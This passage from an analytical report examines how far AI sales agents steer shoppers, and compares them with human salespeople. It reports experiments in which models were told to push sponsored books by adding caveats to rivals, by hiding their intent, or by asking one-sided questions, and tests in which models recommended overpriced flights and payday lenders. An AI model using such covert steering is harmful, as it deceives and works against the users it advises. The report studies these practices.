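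How the agent described the unsponsored books seems to have mattered most. Readers were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the agent gave caveats only for the unsponsored ones than when it treated all books alike in this respect. The difference was 19 points for minimal descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise had no measurable link with choices, but the agent praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were few unpraised ones for comparison.

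These links are only correlations, because the researchers randomised the agents' instructions but not their tactics, which depended on how each conversation developed. A reader with vague tastes might prompt more caveats from the model and also be easier to steer. To test whether caveats lead readers to choose sponsored products, an experimenter would have to forbid them in a random half of the conversations.

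Results from the secretive agent give some indirect support. It used fewer caveats and personal appeals than the other agent, almost never gave unsponsored books minimal descriptions, and redirected fewer people. The eleven tactics statistically account for 57 per cent of the gap in redirection between the two agents, but that estimate relies on the same correlations.

An agent can also steer buyers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 cases with simulated shoppers. After neutral questions, a model picked the sponsored product in 16 cases, and it was the best fit for the shopper in all 16. After one-sided questions, the model picked the sponsored product in 28 cases, and the 12 additional choices were all worse for the shopper. Telling real shoppers to watch for exaggerated praise would not protect them from this.

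### Similar books and low stakes

Chat placement is a cleaner baseline than the search page because the two chat groups saw the same layout and drew on the same five matches. The main difference between them was how the agent talked. Search users could browse up to 50 results in a different format. The choice of baseline changes the estimate modestly, from 38.8 points to 34.4.

But the neutral agent gave no advice. Readers who ask for help and get five catalogue descriptions may pick almost arbitrarily, while those who get a warm recommendation may simply follow it. They might have been just as likely to follow an honest agent that recommended the best match. Adding a group with such an agent would show how much of the sponsored agent's effect came from overriding people's preferences and how much came from choosing for people who were undecided.

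The sponsored books were also close matches to the request, so readers usually lost little by switching to one. Shoppers may resist more when a promoted kettle costs twice as much or lacks a feature they need. But they may not reliably resist, since a chatbot in the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues steered many people into a plainly worse fund. A real advertiser would also target people whom the product suits, which could make steering easier than it was with randomly chosen books.

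Participants in the book experiment spent none of their own money and agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas ordinary shoppers can read reviews and compare prices before paying. RetailWire's *Will Shoppers Ever Stop Second-Guessing AI Brand Recommendations?* (2026) reports a study by the marketing agency Idea Grove, which found that 98 per cent of consumers check other sources when AI recommends a brand they don't know. The agency has a commercial interest in that finding.

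### What a human bookseller would add

The experiment included no human sellers, so it can't show whether 61.2 per cent is high for a seller promoting a particular title. A good bookseller might achieve the same rate.

Researchers could feasibly run the missing comparison with human booksellers. Hackenburg and colleagues had human persuaders logged in alongside the AI, and software assigned each arriving participant to one or the other. A bookshop version would give booksellers the same catalogue and five matches as the AI, and the same instruction to promote one of them. Some people assigned to a bookseller would find nobody free, as happened in that study, so researchers would have to analyze all participants in the group they were assigned to. About 400 more participants would match the size of the existing groups.

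If the booksellers also got 60 per cent of people to choose the sponsored title, the result would mostly reflect how readily people take advice, but if they got only 40 per cent, the AI would have an advantage. That advantage could come partly from the AI's ability to write long, tailored descriptions instantly, which explained most of its lead over human persuaders in the political conversations. But a bookseller can add caveats to the other titles or describe them curtly as easily as a model can.

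Human sellers would probably use different tactics too. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared replies from five models in simulated conversations with popular Reddit replies to similar questions. Although none of the models was told to persuade, almost every model reply contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63 per cent of the human replies. The models relied on logic and framing, while people more often appealed to negative emotions or told personal stories. A bookseller can honestly say that a novel kept her up all night, and a reader may find that more convincing than a paragraph about its themes.

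A comparison group of human booksellers would also show how reliably people follow instructions to promote a particular book. All five models promoted whichever book the software had picked, even if another suited the reader better. Some booksellers might quietly recommend the better book, and others might push the chosen one harder if they earned a commission.

### Other tests of steering

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain talk to a GPT-4 assistant for ten minutes about only two books, both novels by Haruki Murakami. They randomly chose which novel the assistant would favour and told it not to lie. About 36 per cent of people would have made the opposite choice if the assistant had favoured the other book.

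That figure is the difference between two groups that the assistant steered in opposite directions, so it isn't directly comparable with Salvi and colleagues' 34.4 points, although the numbers are almost identical. The study had no neutral group. If the assistant was equally effective in both directions, it moved about 18 per cent of people each way from the choice they would have made with a neutral assistant. The choice was also hypothetical.

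Many more people (61 per cent) noticed the steering in this experiment. The instructions had told them that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they could earn a bonus for answering correctly about the steering. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on what people know beforehand and how researchers ask. Noticing gave only limited protection, since the assistant also swayed people who noticed the steering.

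Other researchers have tested how often models recommend sponsored products that are a bad deal. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as a similar one from another airline. After a mild hint about the sponsorship, most of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten open-weight models and two older ones from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, but individual models ranged from 17 to 81 per cent.

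The models were even more likely to promote sponsors in a more harmful case. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 conversations with a user in financial distress, and the open-weight models did so in 96 per cent of theirs. These tests didn't measure whether shoppers buy what the models recommend, and presumably few people would pay double for a flight if they could see both prices.

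Maier and colleagues also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. It is unclear whether this defence would work against an agent with firm instructions to sell, because these models had only a mild hint. It also requires the user to think of asking for the table.

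### Shoppers who turn suggestions down

AI shopping assistants could strongly steer buyers to sponsored products even if buyers reject most of their suggestions. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. This rate doesn't show how often the products they accept are sponsored, which is what matters to sponsors. For example, a reader who looks at five books and picks one has rejected eight in ten, even if she picks the sponsored one.

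People are also reluctant to let AI decide what they buy. In a survey of 322 American consumers by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, at most 11 per cent were willing to do so, even for things like household supplies. This reluctance offers little protection against steering, because the participants in the book experiment were steered even though they made the final choice themselves.

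Recommendations appear to have much smaller effects in everyday browsing than in experiments. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. When an assistant recommended a brand that the user had shown no recent interest in, 7.2 per cent of users searched for it over the next seven days, compared with 2.9 per cent in similar periods before the conversation. Visits to the brand's own site rose by 2.4 percentage points, and visits to its product pages at retailers rose by 1.0 point.

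The recommendations probably caused some of that rise, because the same measure barely changed for other brands in the category. But nobody assigned the recommendations at random, the data contain no purchases, and both researchers work for a firm that analyses AI recommendations for brands. Unlike participants in the book experiment, these users also didn't have to choose anything. The effect on a shopper who is ready to buy is probably between 1 and 34 points.

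A political experiment gives similar reason for caution. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Over eight weeks, this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Hidden persuasion is easier in shopping, because a shopper who asks which book to buy has already raised the subject. But an agent that has to wait for an opening will still achieve far less than the results of a single intensive session suggest.

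Researchers can't determine the size of the effect from ordinary chat logs. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 real conversations in which people wanted help with a purchase, mostly of accommodation or travel. The assistant offered options or a preference in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase, and no user reported deciding to buy or to give up. One user turned down the suggested accommodation because of its cost and location.

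Surveys offer some evidence, but it relies on people's memories. In one that Tannenbaum cites, 57.5 per cent of American chatbot users said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share said information from a chatbot had put them off a purchase.

### Warnings that reveal the instructions

A "Sponsored" label shows which product somebody paid to promote, but not how the agent will argue for it. A fuller warning seems to work better, at least in politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a warning, the chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people first read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Telling people only that it was an AI made no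 difference.

The fuller warning halved the effect, whereas the label and warning in the bookshop removed only about a sixth of the increase over chat placement. The comparison is loose, because the fuller warning was tested on opinions about policy rather than purchases. But the difference fits the theory that people discount a message once they recognise the tactic behind it. Shoppers who know that the agent was told to talk down the other four books can allow for that, but they can't learn it from a label on the fifth.

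Sellers have little incentive to reveal so much. People who read the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Ordinary labels may have a downside too. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Qin et al., 2026) found that an advertising disclosure on a product people had asked for made the AI seem less neutral and lowered their trust in it.

### Paid content in today's assistants

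The large AI companies say in their public terms that they keep paid content separate from the assistant's own answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles those terms as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Paid content | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers for eligible users of the Free and Go plans | Labelled, visually separate and without influence on answers |
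| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers | Chosen using the whole conversation; an "ad voice" explains the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the summary | Drawn from existing search and shopping campaigns |
| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats disclosed | Meta may use conversations to personalise ads across its platforms |
| Perplexity | Product cards and checkout, but no sponsored listings | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
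| Claude | None | No ads, and no influence by advertisers on answers |

OpenAI began testing ads in early 2026. Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click, and an auction selects ads mainly by their relevance to the conversation. Personalised ads may also draw on a user's past chats. At launch, users could avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence*. Maier and colleagues cite reports that the pilot reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

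Most of these ads resemble the placement versions of the bookshop, where promotion barely changed what people chose, so the 61.2 per cent figure shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of advertising in ChatGPT today. Copilot's "ad voice" comes closer to persuasion, because it gives the user a reason to look at the ad. Qiu and Mei knew of no public system that auctions places inside the text of an answer, although researchers have proposed several ways to run one.

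Ads inside the text would be harder to spot. Qiu and Mei cite evidence that users often miss ads written into replies, including *Ads That Talk Back*, for which Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that serves personalised ads.

Qiu and Mei's list doesn't cover a retailer's own agent, and the persuasive bookshop is a closer model of one. A shop can tell its agent to favour a high-margin kettle without selling an ad. The shopper sees only the advice, so she can't tell whether the agent recommended the kettle because it suits her or because the shop earns more on it.

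## When do human salespeople leave customers worse off?

Human salespeople have long steered customers towards profitable products. The best evidence on how often this harms customers comes from insurance and investments, where researchers can work out which product would have suited the buyer. It is much harder to prove that a shopper should have chosen a different model of a product such as a kettle.

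### Why commission tilts advice

A seller can profit from bad advice if he knows more about the products than the customer does and earns more on some than on others. *How (not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) attributes biased advice about which product to buy to differences in how much the maker and seller can jointly earn on each. Equal margins would remove that bias, though the seller would still want the customer to buy something.

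Firms pay salespeople commission to motivate them to find customers. In *Misselling through Agents* (2009), Inderst and Ottaviani point out that a commission large enough to do this also tempts salespeople to tell every customer to buy, whether or not the product suits them.

The incentive can be very strong, as it was in Indian life insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life and endowment policies combine that cover with savings, so they cost far more. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) mentions one bank that capped first-year commission at 35 per cent of the premium on policies with savings and 25 per cent on term policies. It also compares two ten-year policies from a private insurer, one with savings at 15,140 rupees a year and a term policy at 3,409. At the bank's caps, an agent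 would earn about 5,300 rupees for selling the policy with savings and 850 for the term policy.

The customer does much worse with the expensive policy. He pays 151,400 rupees over ten years and gets 137,782 back if he survives. If he bought the term policy instead and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8 per cent, he would end up with 169,942 rupees, 23 per cent more, and have about ten times as much cover in the meantime.

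### Mystery shoppers and insurance agents

Anagol and colleagues trained people to visit real agents, follow a script and ask for a recommendation. Nine of these mystery shoppers completed 823 meetings in two cities, according to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research centre.

In 60 pilot visits, shoppers told insurance agents that they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, but only 9 per cent of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, among shoppers who needed affordable cover in case they died early, agents told 5 per cent to buy only term insurance and 74 per cent to buy only whole life insurance. Some agents said that term insurance was not for women, or was only for government employees.

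Insurance agents seemed to start from what the customer could pay. When shoppers needed term insurance and said they had heard it was good, agents who recommended it suggested 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000 rupees a year. Those who recommended whole life insurance suggested 522,000 rupees of cover for about 28,000 rupees a year.

Commission doesn't explain all of this. The researchers randomly assigned each shopper an insurance need and a product to say they had heard was good. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when the shopper needed it, and 10 points more likely when the shopper had heard it was good. They went along with customers' mistaken beliefs even when the more suitable product paid a higher commission, presumably because contradicting a customer can lose the sale. Agents' ignorance may also contribute. The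 official study guide for Indian agents claimed that nothing else could replicate whole life insurance, and the published version of the paper (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) includes a survey that examines agents' limited product knowledge as well as their incentives.

The shoppers recorded recommendations, not purchases, so the study doesn't show how many real customers follow such advice. About 90 per cent of Indian buyers bought through an agent, and the agents' recommendations roughly matched what the market sold, but they would also match if agents were offering what most people already wanted.

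### Rivals, disclosure and informed customers

Anagol and colleagues also tested three things that might improve the advice. The first was competition. Some shoppers said their information came from another agent they might buy from, and others said it came from a friend. On average, mentioning a rival agent made no difference. But for shoppers who needed term insurance and leaned towards whole life, it raised the chance that the agent included a term policy by about 10 percentage points. Agents usually offered these shoppers the term policy in addition to whole life, not instead of it.

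Customers who seemed knowledgeable got a similar benefit. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations when shoppers said they knew the main types of policy than when shoppers said they didn't understand them, though this difference was only marginally significant. Agents were no more likely to recommend term insurance alone to the shoppers who seemed knowledgeable.

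Disclosure had the largest effect on what agents recommended, but it didn't improve the advice. From July 2010, India's insurance regulator made agents disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which invest the savings part in shares. Before the rule, 80 to 90 per cent of agents recommended such a policy to shoppers who asked about one. Afterwards, 40 to 65 per cent did. Agents mostly switched to whole life policies, on which the commission was also high and could stay secret. They recommended term insurance no more often than before. (The agents visited before and after the rule differed somewhat. Adjusting for this reduces the fall from 25 to 19 points.)

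A disclosure rule covering every product would close that loophole, but it might backfire. In a laboratory experiment that Anagol and colleagues cite, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest took advantage of the trust this created and gave worse advice. Telling customers what a product will cost them may work better than telling them what the seller earns. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse found that people borrowed less from payday lenders after seeing how the fees add up over time.

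### Financial advisers in the United States

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors posing as clients to American financial advisers. Some auditors presented portfolios that reflected mistakes profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others presented a well-diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees, which ran against the advisers' interests. Advisers failed to correct the profitable mistakes and often encouraged them. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to auditors who presented the index fund portfolio.

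Those clients would probably have been better off without the meeting. ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief on the same audits, estimates that conflicts of interest in the American investment industry cost $17 billion a year and lower customers' returns by an average of 1 per cent. If that means one percentage point a year, $10,000 invested for 20 years would grow to about $26,500 at 5 per cent instead of $32,100 at 6 per cent.

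How much advice counts as unsuitable depends on the standard used to judge it. Anagol and colleagues describe a European Commission study of 1,200 mystery-shopping visits that judged almost 60 per cent of the advice unsuitable. The study counted recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, although standard investment theory says most people should hold some shares. The Indian figures are more convincing because the alternative offered more cover and more money for the same payments.

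### Drug company visits to doctors

Drug companies send sales representatives to promote particular drugs to doctors, often with free meals and samples. The doctor chooses the drug, but the patient takes it, and the patient or an insurer pays for it.

Nineteen American teaching hospitals restricted drug companies' sales visits to doctors between 2006 and 2012. Larkin, Ang and colleagues compared 2,126 of these hospitals' doctors with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, using 16.1 million prescriptions, in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (2017). Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3 per cent of prescriptions in its class. The restrictions lowered that share by 1.67 percentage points (with a margin of error from 1.18 to 2.18), while unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points. NIH's *Prescribing patterns change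 following direct marketing restrictions* (2017) gives the fall as 8.7 per cent of a promoted drug's prescriptions.

The hospitals weren't chosen at random, so something else about them could explain part of the change. But prescribing changed significantly at 8 of the 11 hospitals that limited gifts, limited salespeople's access and enforced both rules, and at only 1 of the 8 that didn't do all three.

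These were mostly redirected prescriptions, which aren't necessarily worse, and the study didn't measure patients' health or costs. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax et al., 2017) covers eight studies of sales visits. Five linked the visits to more frequent, costlier or poorer prescribing, or to doctors hearing of promoted drugs sooner, and the other three had mixed results. So there is fairly strong evidence that sales visits change prescriptions, but weaker evidence that they harm patients.

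### What customers would lose without sellers

Whether a seller harms a customer depends on what the customer would have done otherwise. A man who buys 522,000 rupees of whole life cover would have done better with term insurance and a savings account. But if he would otherwise have bought nothing and he dies in the third year, his family is 522,000 rupees better off, less the premiums. Anagol and colleagues quote a 1906 magazine article claiming that men "do not insure of their own free will", but they say their experiments weren't designed to measure the benefit of getting people to insure at all. This is a large gap, because the harm to people who would have bought term insurance may be smaller than the gain to people who would otherwise have had no cover.

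Commission can also pay for useful work. Anagol and colleagues cite a model by Inderst and Ottaviani in which product makers pay commission so that advisers will learn which products suit which customers. Others argue that customers of expensive funds get benefits that are harder to measure. For example, a nervous saver may get good value for her fees if her adviser's reassurance keeps her invested during a crash.

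Drug representatives tell doctors about new medicines. In an editorial on the hospital study, quoted by Psychiatric News (2017), Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned against restricting representatives' visits without replacing the education those visits provide. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that doctors took up new medicines more slowly where hospitals or laws restricted drug marketing. Slower uptake is a loss if the new medicine is better, but it saves money if the medicine is only more expensive. Bhadraj and Mangalasserri (2026), in *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, add that doctors with many patients and little time depend more on what outsiders tell them.

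Doctors may be able to get the information without the sales motive. In academic detailing, trained educators visit doctors as drug representatives do, but use only non-commercial evidence. Rome and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, say it has been an effective way to encourage evidence-based prescribing since the 1980s. This suggests that personal, persuasive conversation isn't harmful in itself, and that whether it does harm depends largely on who pays for it.

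### Time, reputation and conscience

A bad seller can harm only as many people as he has time to meet. The Indian meetings averaged about 35 minutes, and the industry had 2.7 million agents for 105 million customers, or about 39 customers per agent. Although this limits the harm each seller can do, the industry's total harm is still very large if most agents give the same bad advice.

Reputation should restrain a seller when customers can tell good advice from bad. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested this in a laboratory. Advisers told clients how much jars of coins were worth and earned more if clients overestimated a particular jar. The prospect of client ratings made advisers more honest, unless they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Advisers who disclosed it exaggerated anyway, perhaps because clients already expected them to.

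Reputation probably protects buyers of kettles better than buyers of pensions, because the quality of a financial product is harder to judge. Clients in an experiment can learn what a jar was worth, but someone with a ten-year insurance policy may never find out what the alternative would have paid. In a statement to Congress, Schoar warned that when many customers know little about finance, honest advisers may even lose business to rivals who exaggerate.

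Conscience is the hardest limit to measure. It may be why some Indian agents recommended the cheap policy. But a seller who believes what he read about whole life insurance in the study guide can recommend it in good conscience.

### Firing, licensing and the law

Firms and regulators can remove bad sellers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) tested how well this works, using the records of all 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of regulatory offences, criminal offences or disputes resolved in the customer's favour, and the median settlement was $40,000. Between a quarter and a third of those with a record had offended more than once, and past offenders were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

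Firms do punish misconduct. About half of the advisers who offend in a given year have left their firm by the next year, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year, so about 28 of every 100 offenders are out of the industry for at least a year. The firms that hire offenders tend to employ more past offenders already and to be less likely to fire people for new misconduct.

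Customers could avoid many of these advisers because the records are public. Egan and colleagues suspect that less sophisticated customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common in counties with older and less educated residents, and at firms that serve ordinary savers.

Most poor advice never appears in misconduct records because it is legal. In the years that Egan and colleagues studied, American brokers had to give "suitable" advice, a standard that ideas42 calls vague, while investment advisers had a stricter, fiduciary duty to put the client first. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns of misconduct among brokers and advisers. They cite other work by Egan showing that holding everyone to a fiduciary duty could improve customers' investments, but they doubt that it would be enough to deal with misconduct. Since June 2020, a federal rule,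 Regulation Best Interest, has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when recommending investments.

Cooling-off periods let consumers in the European Union cancel most online, telephone and doorstep purchases within 14 days, and an American federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many doorstep sales. There is little evidence on how much harm these rights prevent. They should work best against pressure, which wears off once the seller has left, and least well against bad advice that the buyer still believes two weeks later. The e-book experiment fits this, since some people gave up their books only once they learned which ones were sponsored. Firms can strengthen this protection by taking back a seller's commission when a customer cancels or complains, one of the remedies that *Misselling through Agents* discusses.

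Liability is the last resort, and it can be expensive for sellers. In Britain, many car dealers who arranged loans could earn more commission by raising the customer's interest rate. Lenders now face a compensation bill of about £9 billion, averaging £829 on each of 12.1 million agreements (Ingham, 2026, *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027*). The regulator first published its advice to customers in January 2024 (FCA, 2024, *Car finance claims*), but most payouts are unlikely before 2027 because of legal challenges. Lenders accuse the regulator of working backwards to justify the scheme (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*). Some customers may get money sooner because lenders can make early offers that match the scheme, but anyone who accepts gives up any further claim (Wraight, 2026, *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme,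 with acceptance final*).

Legal liability also fails to cover most of the cost of conflicted advice. Settlements with customers of American advisers came to almost half a billion dollars a year, about 3 per cent of the $17 billion that ideas42 gives as the cost of conflicts of interest. The two figures cover different conduct, so the percentage is only a rough guide. But a seller who stays within the rules can cost customers a great deal without having to repay it.

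## Does automation carry influence further than human sellers can?

A human seller can influence only the people they have time to talk to. An AI agent can hold thousands of conversations at once for a few cents each, so it could have much more influence in total even if it were no more persuasive than a person in each conversation.

### What one conversation achieves

The persuasion rate puts most of the main results on one scale. It is the share of people persuaded to act among those who would not have acted anyway.

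Fang and colleagues' chatbot persuaded 1.4 per cent of the customers who would not otherwise have bought. Human agents on the same platform raised conversion by about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.94, the share of customers who would not otherwise have bought, gives a comparable rate of 1.5 per cent.

The rate for Tannenbaum's trial takes more steps to calculate because most visitors ignored the agent. The trial was planned on the assumption that 2.2 per cent of visitors would buy. An 8.0 per cent rise on that baseline is 0.176 percentage points across all visitors. If the whole effect came from the 8.07 per cent who wrote to the agent, it raised their conversion by 2.18 points (0.176 divided by 0.0807). Dividing by 0.978, the share who would not have bought anyway, gives a rate of 2.2 per cent. The margin of error on the 8.0 per cent puts the rate between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent.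 Assuming a baseline of 3 per cent instead would give a rate of about 3 per cent.

For redirected purchases, the highest rate is the 47 per cent achieved by the persuasive agent in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

| Seller | Compared with | Effect on purchases | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a shopping platform | Automatic notice | Added | 1.4% |
| Human agents on the same platform | Automatic notice | Added | 1.5% |
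| Javo on 100 websites | No agent | Added | 2.2% |
| Drug company representatives | Restricted visits | Redirected | 2.0% |
| Persuasive book agent | Neutral agent | Redirected | 47% |
| Persuasive book agent with labels | Neutral agent | Redirected | 39% |
| Book agent hiding its intent | Neutral agent | Redirected | 19% |

AI agents and human chat staff both persuade one or two people in every hundred to make an added purchase. The study of live chat about tablets on Alibaba can't settle the comparison because its reported rise could be relative or in percentage points. With a 10 per cent chance of buying to begin with, the share of people persuaded would be 1.8 per cent if the rise is relative and about 18 per cent if it is in percentage points.

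Customers served by Javo and by human staff bought at almost the same rate, but the true conversion rates could differ by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. That is more than a quarter of the 2.2 points that Javo seems to add, so Javo could be noticeably better or worse than the staff at persuading people.

The table doesn't show that AI is 20 times better than people at redirecting choices. The figure for drug representatives comes from Larkin and colleagues' study of teaching hospitals that restricted visits. The restrictions didn't end all visits, and the average includes doctors whom no representative had visited, so the effect of a single visit is probably larger. Doctors also have established habits and must consider their patients, while the readers were picking a free book from titles they mostly didn't know.

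### From one conversation to total influence

A seller's total influence depends on four quantities:

$$\text{added revenue} = N \times s \times d \times v$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who could start a conversation, $s$ is the share who do, $d$ is the added purchases per conversation, and $v$ is the value of each purchase. Most experiments measure $d$. Automation mainly changes how many conversations a firm can afford.

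Suppose a shop with a million visitors a month sells $60 kettles. An AI agent and a human employee each add two purchases per 100 conversations. The shop has $4,800 to spend, and conversations cost what they did in Tannenbaum's trial.

| | AI agent | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation | $0.06 | $3.40 |
| Conversations for $4,800 | 80,000 | About 1,400 |
| Added purchases | 1,600 | 28 |
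| Added revenue | $96,000 | About $1,700 |

The AI has 57 times as much influence on sales as the employee, entirely because its conversations are cheaper. If the employee were twice as persuasive, the AI would still have 28 times as much.

Each added purchase costs the shop $3 with the AI and $170 with the employee. No shop would pay $170 to sell a $60 kettle, but a hotel or a furniture shop might pay it for a large order. In Tannenbaum's trial, 17 of the 20 sites that already had staffed chat sold furniture or accommodation. Automation therefore extends personal selling to products too cheap to justify paying an employee to sell them.

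If the shop rented its agent at 60 cents a conversation, the gap would be smaller, and the AI would have about six times the employee's influence for the same money. The effect also varies between shops. Tannenbaum estimates that Javo could raise a new site's revenue per visitor by 2.3 to 17.7 per cent.

A shop that already answers every chat would mostly save money by switching to automation. It might also gain some conversations outside working hours, since Tannenbaum assumed that only half the visitors to staffed sites would arrive while staff were on duty. That could roughly double the number of conversations, but not increase it 57-fold.

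### What else automation changes

A chatbot can serve customers in many languages at any hour, without the expense of hiring native speakers for each market. The platform in Fang and colleagues' study supports about 20 languages but handles many service requests through English-speaking staff in the Philippines, because native speakers would cost roughly three times as much.

Automation also makes the quality of selling more uniform. Some groups of shop associates sell more than twice as much as others, but a single AI agent gives every customer the same seller. A firm with weak staff therefore gains more than one with excellent staff. A fault in the agent can also reach every customer, though the firm can stop it quickly. Tannenbaum's monitoring rules led to pauses on two sites, for five days in total, after unauthorised discount offers.

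An AI agent can learn from far more conversations than any person will ever have. Javo's training data contained 4.6 million conversations. A human seller who handled 20 chats a day, 230 days a year, would need 1,000 years to have that many. Tannenbaum first trained the model to write the seller's next message from everything said so far. The model was then trained on 190,000 pairs of seller messages sent at similar points in different conversations. In each pair, one message came before progress towards a sale and the other before the customer stalled or left, and the model learned to prefer the former. On the test with simulated customers, the original model scored 5.73 out of 10, the model after the first stage scored 6.51, and the finished agent scored 7.01.

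With all this experience, Javo performed about as well as ordinary chat staff. One reason it did no better may be that a message sent just before a purchase doesn't always cause it, since the customer may already have decided. The training also counted a booking or a stated intention to buy as success, whether or not the product suited the customer.

Remembering customers may matter less than firms hope. An agent can keep a record of every past conversation, whereas an employee who leaves takes much of that knowledge with them. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, using personal details made political conversations less than half a point more persuasive, and the sales trials didn't test long-term memory. Memory could still help a seller recommend the right spare part or avoid phoning a customer who dislikes calls.

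The biggest difference may be that a firm can more easily change what all its sellers say when they are AI agents. India's life insurers paid human agents commission to favour expensive policies, but some still recommended the cheap ones. In the book experiment, all five models promoted the books they were told to.

If 8 per cent of the 80,000 people who chat with the kettle shop's agent buy something, as Tannenbaum assumed, they make about 6,400 purchases a month. An instruction to promote one kettle would redirect about 2,200 of those purchases if it moved choices by 34 percentage points, as in the book experiment. That is more than the 1,600 purchases the agent adds. A shift of 1 point would redirect 64. The true figure probably lies between the two, but the shop could measure it within days at almost no cost.

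Firms can also extend the technology to new tasks quickly. The platform Fang and colleagues studied used generative AI for a handful of tasks in 2023, more than 40 in 2024 and more than 60 in 2025.

### How many shoppers use AI so far?

By late 2026, many people asked AI for shopping advice, but far fewer trusted it to buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23 per cent trusted it to handle transactions. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that one in five shoppers began their shopping with AI during Cyber Week, the American sales period around Thanksgiving.

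Wahba cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that found less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic comes directly from AI assistants. A fifth of shoppers could still start with AI, because many of them later go to the shop directly or use the retailer's own assistant. Amazon credits its assistant with $12 billion in added sales. That is probably an overestimate, and even so it is only 2 per cent of Amazon's business, according to Wahba.

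Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American shops from AI services rose by 91 per cent in a year. These visits were 72 per cent more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. That looks much better than Kaiser and Schulze's earlier results for ChatGPT, but those cover a whole year of mostly ordinary days. Adobe's figure also doesn't measure persuasion, since someone who asks an assistant for the best Cyber Monday price on a particular television has probably already decided to buy one.

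Purchasing agents, which place the order themselves, have grown even faster from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the orders Forter checks for online shops, found 197 times as many agent-placed orders during Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is equal to about one dollar in 2,000 of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same days a year earlier.

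Poor performance may be one reason for the low use. Wahba describes a test in which Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 times each. Only 57 per cent of attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games.

### Attention, rivals and novelty

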